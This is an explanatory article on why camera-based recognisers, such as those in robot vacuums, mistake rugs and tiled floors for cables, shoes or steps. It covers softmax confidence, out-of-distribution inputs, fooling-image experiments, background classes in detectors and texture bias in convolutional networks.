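# Why vision systems mistake unfamiliar patterns, such as floor patterns, for familiar objects

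## What a vision system learns and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A recogniser is software that has learned from example pictures to attach object names to an image or parts of it. Photo libraries, cars and household robots all use recognisers. When a recogniser is given a pattern unlike the pictures it learned from, such as a woven rug or a tiled floor, it sometimes reports a familiar object that isn't there. To explain this error, we need to know how a recogniser gets from an image to a name, and what makes a pattern count as unlike the pictures it learned from.

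Suppose a small robot vacuum, with its camera 10 cm above the floor, approaches a rug that has a thin dark line looping along its border, a row of oval medallions, and a broad black band at one end. The software reports a cable, a shoe, or a step, although the rug is flat and has nothing on it.

The example is invented, but real robot vacuums have similar features and problems. iRobot's support page *Camera, PrecisionVision™, and Obstacle Image Review* lists cords and shoes among the obstacles that Roomba vacuums with a front camera should recognise. The robot places a temporary keep-out zone around such an object. Roborock, another manufacturer, warns that dark carpets can trigger the cliff sensors that keep its robots from driving off stairs, so the phantom step may come from a cliff sensor rather than the camera.

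Robots of this sort carry a camera because their other sensors miss some obstacles. Many navigate by lidar, a laser rangefinder whose common two-dimensional form measures distances in a single horizontal plane. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) presents a dataset with 42 types of obstacle, all too low for this kind of lidar to detect. RTINGS, a product-testing site, notes in *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* that obstacle recognition applies AI to the image from a single camera. The robot therefore has to find cables in a flat image, where many other things look like a cable.

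### From pixels to features

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. In an example from *Exploration 4.2*, an Oregon State University course page on computer vision, a pixel with the values 10, 14 and 247 is bright blue. *Matching Multiple Perspectives for Efficient Representation Learning* (Pantazis and Salvaris, 2022) uses frames from iRobot vacuums at 640 by 480 pixels, so each frame has 921,600 numbers, none of which indicates where a rug ends and the floorboards begin.

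The simplest recogniser goes from this array to names in one step. Stanford CS231n's *Lecture 2* (2025) gives the example of a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. The recogniser combines these with adjustable numbers called weights to produce ten scores, one for each category, and the highest score decides the label. In the linear version, each score is a weighted sum of all the pixel values, which takes 30,720 weights in total. But any design that ties each weight to a fixed pixel position can easily fail when an object moves. If a dog takes a step to the left, as in the example on the Oregon State page, its pixels are multiplied by different weights and the answer may change completely.

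A convolutional network avoids this problem by using small grids of weights called kernels, each of which slides across the whole image. At each position, the network multiplies the kernel's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Suppose a 3-by-3 kernel has −1 in each cell of its top row, 0 in the middle row and +1 in the bottom row, and black counts as 0 and white as 1. A patch that is black in its top row and white in its bottom row gives a sum of 3. An evenly grey patch gives 0, and a patch with white on top and black below gives −3. The sums, arranged in a grid, form a feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs in the image. A feature here is any pattern that makes some part of the network produce a high number.

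This kernel outputs 3 at the lower edge of a black cable on a white floor and also at the lower edge of a black line woven into a white rug. Because the output is the same, distinguishing the cable from the woven line requires a later stage of the network or another sensor.

A layer is a set of kernels side by side. LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten characters, has six kernels in its first convolutional layer and sixteen in its second. The second layer takes the first layer's feature maps as its input, so it responds to combinations of edges. The third responds to combinations of those combinations, and so on. According to the course page, the deepest layers respond to entire objects such as dogs and cats, but nothing in the construction guarantees that a deep layer responds to the object rather than to a pattern that usually appears with it.

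Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can classify images without using convolution to compute features. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Its layers combine information from different patches, however far apart they are. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, and can label or describe an image in words instead of choosing from one fixed list of labels.

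Designers decide separately how a system's final stage uses its features. A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector draws boxes in the image and labels the contents of each, but it can also report nothing. Pantazis and Salvaris used both in sequence. A detector called CenterNet drew boxes in the robot's frames, and a convolutional network then sorted the contents of each box, at 112 by 112 pixels, into 12 categories of household object, including cables, socks, shoes and pet waste. In such a system, if the detector mistakenly draws a box around a rug medallion, the classifier must label it as one of the objects, unless its designers have added a category for "none of these".

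### How labelled examples set the weights

Programmers do not write the kernels by hand. *Lecture 2*, from an earlier year of the Stanford course (Li and Adeli, 2023), points out that there is no obvious way to hard-code the recognition of a cat, unlike the sorting of a list of numbers. The lecture instead proposes collecting labelled images, training a classifier on them, and evaluating it on new images.

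Training begins with weights that are random or taken from an earlier network. The training program runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and computes a number called the loss, which is large when the scores favour the wrong labels. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next batch. After many rounds, the kernels detect whatever patterns helped the network get the labels right.

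The network may learn kernels for any pattern that is common in the dog pictures and rare in the cat pictures, whether or not a person would count it as part of being a dog. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut feature" for a feature that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

The pictures very often come from ImageNet, a collection that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li started in 2006. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images in it, covering 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy. The yearly competition used 1,000 of these categories, and its classification task used photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one correct label. ImageNet also influences systems that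 never have to name its categories. Pantazis and Salvaris started their network from ImageNet weights and then trained it further on pictures from the vacuums, so photographs from the web had shaped the robot recogniser's features before it received any pictures from the vacuums.

### The training distribution

A set of training pictures is a sample from the training distribution, which is all the labelled images that the same collection method would produce if it continued forever. This distribution depends on who took the pictures, where, and with what camera, and on which names the labellers could choose from.

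Researchers usually test a recogniser by splitting one collection of pictures at random, training it on one part and testing it on the other. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the random split ensures that both parts come from the same distribution. A good test score is therefore evidence only that the recogniser works on more pictures of the same sort.

Pictures from a camera 10 cm above the floor look rather different from those on Flickr. The rug fills the lower half of the frame, its near edge looks enormous, and its pattern runs together towards the horizon. Other small robots have the same problem. *Ground-level Viewpoint Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) deals with four-legged robots whose low line of sight differs from the human-height views on which navigation models usually train. The dataset of low obstacles mentioned above does include patterned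 floors, but its camera was mounted at 60 cm, six times as high as the one in the rug example.

The obvious remedy is to train on the robot's own pictures. iRobot's researchers trained on frames that robots took during their normal cleaning routes in hundreds of employees' homes. The camera, height and lighting in such pictures are much closer to what the robot encounters in use, but the pictures cannot include every rug.

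### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the system trained on, and it can differ in two ways. A known object may look different, such as a shoe under a red lamp, which researchers call covariate shift. Or the input may belong to none of the system's categories, which is called semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. Its example of semantic shift is a system that is shown a bicycle but has no category for bicycles. Its example of covariate shift is a system used at night, when the categories may be familiar but performance is likely to drop.

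*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift and semantic shift in terms of an image, x, and its label, y. Under covariate shift, the probability of the images, P(x), changes between training and use, but the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), does not. For example, a shoe in odd lighting is still a shoe. The correct label is on the system's list, and a better recogniser would give it. Under semantic shift, the labels in use and the labels in training do not overlap, so every label that would now be correct had probability zero during training. Because the system's list contains no correct label, the only good response is to decline to label the image.

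Researchers disagree about what "out-of-distribution" should cover. *COOkeD* (2025) counts known categories in new lighting or a new style as in-distribution, because a classifier should handle them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, reports that most work follows this narrow usage, though some researchers want systems to flag such changes in appearance, known as covariate shift, too. It adds that the meaning of "distribution" depends on the application. The broader usage suits a robot better, because misidentifying a strange-looking floor can stop it just as misidentifying an unknown object can.

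Whether a rug pattern is a semantic shift or a covariate shift depends on the system's list of names, so the same rug can be one for one system and the other for another. For a classifier whose categories are cables, shoes, socks and similar objects, it is usually a semantic shift, because "rug" isn't among the choices. For a floor detector, which marks the parts of an image that are drivable floor, it is a covariate shift, because the correct answer, "floor", is available but this floor looks unlike the ones in training. An object detector fits neither case neatly. Its correct output is no box, which it can produce, but whether it does depends on how well its training covered the many things that are not objects. Russakovsky and colleagues describe one provision for this in the ImageNet competition, whose detection training set included negative images, known not to contain some of the object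 categories.

The lists of recognisable objects also differ between products and change over time. iRobot's support page lists socks for the Roomba j7 but not for the j6, whose list consists of cords and pet waste. In *Why is AIVI occasionally unable to recognize certain objects?* (2020), Ecovacs listed six objects that its vacuums could recognise at the time and promised to add more through software updates. Such an update can turn an object that was a semantic shift into a familiar one, even if nothing in the house changes.

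The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science* points out that when models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text, are trained on vast and diverse data, it becomes hard to name an image that is clearly outside that data. A vision-language model may well have learned the word "rug" from many pictures, but that does not guarantee it will apply the word to this rug when seen from 10 cm above the floor.

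### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a report of an object or obstacle that isn't there. The rug's cable, shoe and step are all false alarms. A miss is a real object that goes unreported. The Ecovacs page is for customers whose robots have missed objects, for example by rolling over a sock or an electrical cord, or pushing a slipper around for a long time. For false alarms, iRobot's app has a "Not an obstacle" button, which the owner can use when the photograph shows no obstacle.

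Researchers measure both how many objects a detector misses and how often it raises false alarms. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Improving one usually worsens the other. A detector assigns each possible report a confidence, which is a probability between 0 and 1, and its designers choose the minimum confidence required for a report. If they lower that minimum, a robot looking for cables will find more of the real ones but also mistake more rug patterns for cables. Neither measure is enough on its own, because a detector that never reports anything has no false alarms but misses every object.

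An error that makes a robot swerve at a rug can arise at any of six stages: the sensor, the features, the label, the depth estimate, the robot's obstacle map, or the motion it plans from that map. The phantom cable and the phantom shoe arise in the features or the label. The phantom step can arise in the sensor or the depth estimate, with no recogniser involved. In that case, a better recogniser would not remove it.

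## Why a classifier names an object when none is there

When a robot's classifier labels a rug medallion "shoe", the last step of its calculation guarantees that some object wins. By that point the network has computed a raw score, called a logit, for each category on its list. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of category i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

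Here zᵢ is the logit of category i, n is the number of categories, and exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by their total makes the results sum to one. The classifier's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. With 12 categories, it can't fall below one twelfth, or about 8%, however badly the image fits them. A designer could ignore a confidence of 8%, but the confidence is often much higher.

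Suppose a classifier's only categories are shoe, sock and cable. For a photograph of a shoe, it computes the logits (4, 0, 0). Since exp(4) is 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, its confidence in "shoe" is 54.6 divided by 56.6, or about 96%. For the rug medallion, it computes (−8, −12, −12). If a logit measures how well a category fits, none of the three fits the medallion, but the confidence in "shoe" is again about 96%. Each logit is 12 lower than it was for the shoe, which multiplies every exponential by exp(−12), and that factor cancels in the division. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence in "shoe" is high whenever "shoe" fits much better than the other two categories, even if it fits badly.

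The fact that all three logits are so low doesn't necessarily justify rejecting the medallion, because ordinary training doesn't make the overall level of the logits meaningful. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct label, so it also depends only on the differences between logits. Even so, some methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs use the size of the logits.

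Scaling up the logits, unlike shifting them, raises the confidence. The logits (2, 1, 0) give a confidence of 67%, and multiplying them by five, to (10, 5, 0), gives 99% with the categories in the same order. So if a bold version of a pattern produces the same features as a faint one, only stronger, the classifier's confidence may rise to nearly 100% without any new evidence about which object it is.

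### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this scaling can push confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

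Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number α moves the input along a straight line away from zero. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex (it has no dents), the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. After that, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The fastest-growing logit pulls further ahead of the others, and softmax turns the widening gap into a confidence approaching 100%.

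The proof assumes that no two categories have identical weights in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement. Even then, the result holds only for almost every starting image. The network must also be piecewise linear throughout, so the theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, whose attention layers multiply features by one another. The most important condition for photographs is that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out.

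The researchers tried the construction anyway, on random noise. The median scaling factor α needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most of the scaled images had values too large to be valid. But when the researchers forced the values back into the permitted range, the standard networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. A network can therefore be extremely confident about a meaningless image even when the image is valid.

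A photograph of a rug isn't necessarily far from the training data in the theorem's sense. Its pixel values lie in the same range as those of other photographs, and its lines, curves and patches of colour occur in ordinary photographs too. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the background regions of many out-of-distribution images are highly similar to those of training images. For example, a training picture of a shoe may well have a patterned carpet behind it. The theorem shows that high confidence doesn't prove that an image resembles the training data, but it doesn't determine the label or confidence a classifier will give a particular rug.

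### Images built to raise confidence

In the classic experiment on this error, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a computer to generate images that trained convolutional networks would assign to each of their categories with high confidence. They tested a version of LeNet that read MNIST digits and a version of AlexNet that sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Most of the images looked like static or abstract patterns, rather than the recognisable pictures the researchers had hoped for.

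Their main method was an evolutionary search in which no person judged the images. The program stored the best image found so far for each category. At each step it copied one of these images, altered the copy at random, and ran it through the classifier. If the copy got a higher confidence in any category than that category's stored image, it replaced that image.

The researchers represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel's values started as random noise and changed independently, so the results looked like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Changing this network altered many pixels at once, and its mathematical functions, such as sine waves, produced repetition and symmetry. The CPPN images are more relevant to rugs because they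 have the regularity of decorative patterns, and a juried student exhibition accepted some of them as art.

| Classifier's training data | Encoding | Generations of search | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static usually failed to get a high score from the ImageNet network, though it reached at least 99% in 45 categories. The regular patterns scored about as high as real photographs. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, the network's median confidence was 60.3% overall and 86.7% when its label was correct.

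A third method, gradient ascent, used the calculation that normally trains a network but adjusted the pixels instead of the weights. It started from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added, then changed the pixels to raise the network's confidence in the target category. These images also reached 99.99% confidence but were still mostly unrecognisable.

Many of the CPPN images contained some feature of their category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues thought people wouldn't guess these labels unaided, but could often see the reason for them once they knew the answer. Many images also repeated one element over and over. Removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence, usually by a small amount. Adding more buttons than a real remote control has still raised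 the network's confidence in "remote control".

One explanation is that a classifier divides the space of all possible images among its categories, and the region it assigns to "starfish" can be much larger than the part containing real starfish photographs. The classifier can label an image deep inside that region "starfish" with high confidence, even if the image is far from every real starfish photograph. It estimates P(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but not P(x), the probability of the image itself, so it has no measure of how unusual the image is.

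Some of these images also fooled networks other than the one that had guided the search. When two ImageNet networks had the same design but different random starting weights, the second gave the same label as the first to an average of 64% of the images evolved for the first, although both were at least 99% confident for only 6% of the images. Networks with different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 categories, both rates are far above chance. The networks had evidently learned some of the same features, but many images depended on the peculiarities of one network.

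Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend against such images by adding a "fooling images" category, retraining the network, and running the search again. This failed for MNIST. They repeated the cycle until they had 15 networks, and the last still gave newly evolved images a median confidence of 99.15%. For ImageNet they added 9,000 CPPN images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary category, and the median confidence for new images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN images, which people had bred on a website, into the new category. It had learned what CPPN images look like in general, so the result doesn't show that it would reject a woven rug.

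### Patterns that nobody searched for

The search in these experiments ran for thousands of generations and kept whatever raised the classifier's confidence. The experiments prove that confidently mislabelled patterns exist. But people don't design rugs through such a search, so the results provide very little evidence of how common those patterns are on real floors.

Hein and colleagues tested classifiers on noise images, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing values at random, then blurring the result to create larger blotches. The average confidence on these images was 46% for the MNIST network, 61% for one trained on photographs in 100 categories, 72% for one trained on house numbers, and 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 network. When the researchers searched among slightly altered versions of the noise for the most confidently labelled ones, all four averages rose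 to 100%. So a search makes the error much worse, but a network can be fairly confident about a noise pattern without one.

Real photographs of the wrong subject had a similar effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 74% on pictures of classrooms, which are outside its ten categories. That is surprisingly close to its 95% average on its own test pictures. These were small networks from 2018 working on small images, so the percentages may not apply to a current robot.

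Hein and colleagues also trained networks on noise, with equal probability for every category as the target. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on new noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten categories, but its confidence on classroom photographs hardly changed, from 73.8% to 73.5%. The house-number network's confidence on the same photographs fell from 72% to 36%. The researchers found that confidence was harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images had a structure similar to the training images. This training would therefore probably help less with rugs, which share many lines and textures with photographs of household objects.

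In at least one published case, a detector mistook a decorative pattern for an object even though nobody had searched for a pattern that would fool it. *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection* (2021) shows the object detector YOLOv5 labelling the design on a pot as three aeroplanes. The picture illustrates an error that the paper's method removes, so it can't indicate how often such errors occur. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for ordinary rugs or tiles.

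### The background option in detectors

YOLOv5 made this mistake even though a detector can report that it found no objects. Detectors differ in how they reach that result. In Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the first stage gives many candidate regions an "objectness" score, which measures how likely each is to contain an object of any kind. It passes on the highest-scoring regions without requiring a minimum score, so even a bare floor supplies candidates. For each candidate, the second stage then computes a probability for every object category and one for "background".

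Wu, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that the usual software picks the most probable object category and ignores the background probability when it chooses a category. If a medallion gets 60% for background, 30% for shoe and 10% for sock, and the minimum confidence is 25%, the detector reports a shoe even though background was the most probable. Wu and colleagues instead discarded a region when background had the highest probability.

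But a better rule helps only if the background probability is right. A detector learns "background" from examples, much as it learns "shoe". These examples are the parts of its training pictures that contain none of the listed objects. If they were mostly plain carpet, floorboards and lawn, training hasn't taught the detector to treat rows of dark oval medallions as background. The medallions may have more in common with the shoes it trained on than with the floors.

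Standard tests hide this weakness. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *From COCO to COCO-FP* that detectors had improved greatly on COCO, a standard collection of labelled scenes, but had made limited progress on false alarms caused by background clutter. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, give one reason: COCO and a similar collection called LVIS rarely include pictures without a target object. Common training software even filters such pictures out, so a robot's detector may never be trained on a photograph of an empty floor, although that would be useful.

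Wu and colleagues measured false alarms on pictures chosen to contain no target objects. They built two new test sets because about 13% of the objects that detectors found in an older "no target" set were targets, which overstated the detectors' errors. Each new set has 1,000 pictures. The first shows things that resemble the trained categories, and the second shows very different things, including backgrounds with no recognisable object. The correct number of detections in both sets is zero. At a minimum confidence of 25%, a YOLOv10 detector trained on everyday photographs reported 946 objects in the first set and 440 in the second, and a version trained on driving scenes reported 701 and 666. The second set mixes plain backgrounds with unfamiliar objects, so its totals are not a false-alarm rate for floors.

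The researchers then trained both detectors further on about 2,000 added pictures of objects that resembled the target categories, with everything in them labelled as background. On the set of very different pictures, false alarms fell from 440 to 131 for one detector and from 666 to 85 for the other. The driving detector lost about one percentage point of accuracy on its normal task. The extra pictures came from a separate collection, so the detectors hadn't simply memorised the test pictures. This result is more encouraging than the one from training on noise, probably because the extra pictures showed real things that were easy to confuse with the targets.

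### When the list of objects is a prompt

Newer open-vocabulary detectors look for objects that the user names instead of choosing from a short, fixed list, but they can still report objects that aren't there. Ruis and colleagues tested eight of them by asking for one object at a time, including objects known to be absent from the picture. A version of one detector, LLMDet, averaged 2.4 false alarms per picture for each absent object at a minimum confidence of 25%. In their opening example, another detector, Grounding DINO, detects a "tractor" in a picture of a golden retriever. Because the pictures contained other objects, the test shows that a detector can give a real object the wrong name, which is slightly different from naming an object on an empty floor.

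Ruis and colleagues trace the error to attention layers that mix the prompt's words into the image's features. Attention gives each word a share, and the shares sum to one, as softmax probabilities do in a classifier. If the image shows a dog and the prompt's only word is "tractor", every part of the dog has to take in some of the features of "tractor". Adding "grass" to the prompt usually removes the mistake when there is grass in the picture, but adding the names of other absent objects doesn't.

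Ruis and colleagues therefore added meaningless entries to the prompt to absorb the unwanted attention, and discarded any detection assigned to them. They measured accuracy with the minimum confidence set high enough to allow only one false alarm per hundred requests for absent objects. For a small version of LLMDet, average precision, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.045 to 0.223. The problem was much smaller in detectors that compare words and image only at the end. Still, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that one of these, YOLO-World, produced far fewer false alarms in cluttered pictures of plants when the prompt included an empty entry as a background category.

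SAM 3, a model from Meta, outlines every instance of a named object in an image. One part of the model estimates the probability that the object is present at all, and other parts score particular locations on the assumption that it is (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). The model multiplies each location's score by that probability, so a low probability lowers every score.

The model also has to learn this estimate from examples where the named object is absent. Carion and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of "hard negatives" per image, which are names of absent things that the model is likely to report by mistake. They scored its yes-or-no answers about presence on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score rose from 0.44 with no hard negatives to 0.62 with five and 0.68 with thirty. The model outlined objects that were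 present almost equally well throughout, so learning what an object looks like had not taught it when to answer that the object is absent.

A stronger "nothing here" option can also make a model miss real objects. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that, for camouflaged objects and edges, the model's features often locate what the user asked for, but its presence score suppresses the detection. A home robot could miss a real cable this way, particularly a dark one lying along the dark border of a rug.

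## Texture as evidence for what an object is

Softmax forces a classifier to choose some label for a rug, but it doesn't explain why the label is "dog" rather than "shoe". One explanation, which researchers worked out mainly in 2018 and 2019, is that convolutional networks recognise objects largely by texture (the local, repeating appearance of a surface) and much less by outline. If so, a rug with a shaggy pile may contain most of the evidence such a network needs to label it an animal. The experiments used older networks, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and newer models score differently on the same tests. But the experiments still show how a pattern can provide evidence for an object that isn't there.

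### Naming objects from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge built a network that judges each small patch of an image separately. They started from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and replaced many of its 3-by-3 kernels with 1-by-1 kernels, which don't combine neighbouring positions. Each final feature of the resulting network, called a BagNet, depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

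A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch and turns them into a score for every category. It then averages each category's scores over all the patches, regardless of their positions. Softmax converts these averages, the logits, into probabilities. The name comes from "bag of words", an older method of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order.

Suppose a classifier of this kind has only three categories, dog, shoe and sock, and receives a photograph of a rug divided into 100 patches. Twenty patches show a shaggy pile that resembles fur, and the classifier scores each of them 15 for "dog" and 0 for the other two categories. The other 80 patches are plain and score 0 for every category. Averaged over all the patches, the logit for "dog" is 20 × 15 / 100, or 3, and the other two logits are 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the confidence in "dog"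 is 20.1 / (20.1 + 1 + 1), or 91%.

A single furry patch would have raised the logit for "dog" to only 0.15 and the confidence to 37%, barely above the 33% that three equal logits produce. Forty furry patches would have raised the confidence to 99.5%. Evidence for another category doesn't necessarily prevent the error. If each of the 80 plain patches gave "sock" a score of 3, the logit for "sock" would be 2.4, and "dog" would still have the highest confidence, at 63%. The result is the same whether the furry patches form a dog's body or a stripe along the edge of the rug, because no step of the calculation checks for a head or legs.

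The numbers in this example are invented, but real BagNets work surprisingly well. Researchers often score ImageNet classifiers by top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the five most probable. Brendel and Bethge's network reached 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. With 17-pixel patches, which each cover less than 1% of the image, it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 70.0% for 9-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50, which can combine information from the whole image, reached 92.9%.

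Brendel and Bethge replaced each of a BagNet's patch scores with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. For certain thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. A BagNet can therefore work with little more than a count of the patches that favour each category, so a pattern that repeats one motif dozens of times is a particularly difficult input.

Because every patch has its own scores, the patches that led to a label are easy to find. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the training pictures held the fish up. Lettering was strong evidence for "book jacket", so the networks confused book jackets with websites and printed T-shirts. One photograph that both a BagNet and the ordinary network VGG-16 mislabelled contained a green blanket with a texture like guacamole, the closest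 thing in these experiments to a rug.

In the photographs that Brendel and Bethge examined, most of the texture that counted as evidence lay around the outlines of objects and on details such as eyes and legs. The BagNets made little use of backgrounds, including the forest behind a deer.

BagNets do well on ImageNet using only local patches, but this doesn't prove that ordinary networks use them in the same way, so Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary networks too. They scrambled photographs into textures with a program that keeps local features but destroys their arrangement. People found many of these images very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The program doesn't work for ResNets, so this result may not extend to them.

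For a BagNet, five unconnected bicycle wheels are stronger evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the network adds up the evidence from each wheel whether or not a frame connects them. In an ordinary network, the effect of a wheel could depend on the frame. Brendel and Bethge tested several ordinary networks for this dependence by masking parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects. The effects of distant parts depended more on each other in deeper and more accurate networks, so the simple addition in the rug example describes those networks less well.

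### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In ordinary photographs, texture and shape nearly always match the same object, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues separated the two with cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one category and the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave it a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of the network's three most probable labels was a kind of cat.

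The researchers made these images by style transfer, which combines the content of one photograph with the texture of another. A program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels until the image meets two conditions. First, a trained network's deep features must have high values in the same places as for the cat photograph, which preserves the cat's outline and the layout of its parts. Second, the network's features must occur together as often as they do in the photograph of elephant skin, regardless of their location, which reproduces the skin's texture.

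The 16 categories were five kinds of animal (cats, dogs, bears, elephants and birds), five vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and aeroplanes) and six household objects (chairs, clocks, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards). For each category, the researchers collected ten photographs of objects on a white background and three pictures of textures, keeping only pictures that all four of their networks recognised. They then made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

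The texture image for an animal was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object such as a bottle, it was often a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a group of many bottles counts as a texture even though a single bottle doesn't. By that definition, the rows of medallions on a rug are also a texture, although each medallion has its own shape.

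Ninety-seven people took part across nine experiments, ten of them in the main cue-conflict experiment. Each image appeared for less than a third of a second, followed by visual noise that limited further processing in the brain. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

The researchers measured shape bias, which is the share of answers that named the shape's category among those that named either the shape's or the texture's. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks chose the texture more often than the shape. In a further experiment, the researchers told ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

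These percentages leave out the answers that matched neither cue. A substantial fraction of the images was hard for both people and networks, and researchers have since criticised the test. But the networks also had difficulty with shape when the cues did not conflict. They recognised greyscale photographs of the objects about as well as coloured ones. When the objects were shown as solid black silhouettes, the networks' accuracy fell far below that of people, and the gap was even larger for drawings made only of edges.

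### Training on pictures in borrowed styles

A network may rely on texture because its design requires it, or because texture was enough to label its training pictures. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which texture was useless for identifying objects. They redrew every picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur kept its outline but might have the texture of a watercolour, so fur was no longer a reliable sign of an animal.

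A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached 10.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on these stylised pictures, compared with 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures reached 79.0% on them, and its shape bias was 81%, up from 22% when trained on ordinary pictures. The same ResNet-50 design could therefore learn to use shape when texture no longer identified the object.

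The researchers also claimed that this training makes networks more accurate and more robust, but the results depend on how the training is done. They compared four versions of ResNet-50 on three measures: how often the network's most probable label for an ordinary ImageNet picture was correct, the precision of an object detector that used the network's features, and the error on pictures corrupted by effects such as noise, blur and weather. A lower score is better on the last measure, which isn't a simple percentage of mistakes.

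| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection precision | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary | 76.7% | 75.1% | 73.8 |

Training only on stylised pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 16 percentage points and slightly raised the corruption error. In another set of tests, it made the network more robust to most distortions, such as added noise and lower contrast, but more sensitive to blur. The clear improvements came from mixing the two kinds of picture. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the greater variety of the training pictures rather than from shape bias itself. The gain in detection is probably the most interesting result for a home robot, although the test used ordinary photographs and didn't measure false alarms on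 floors.

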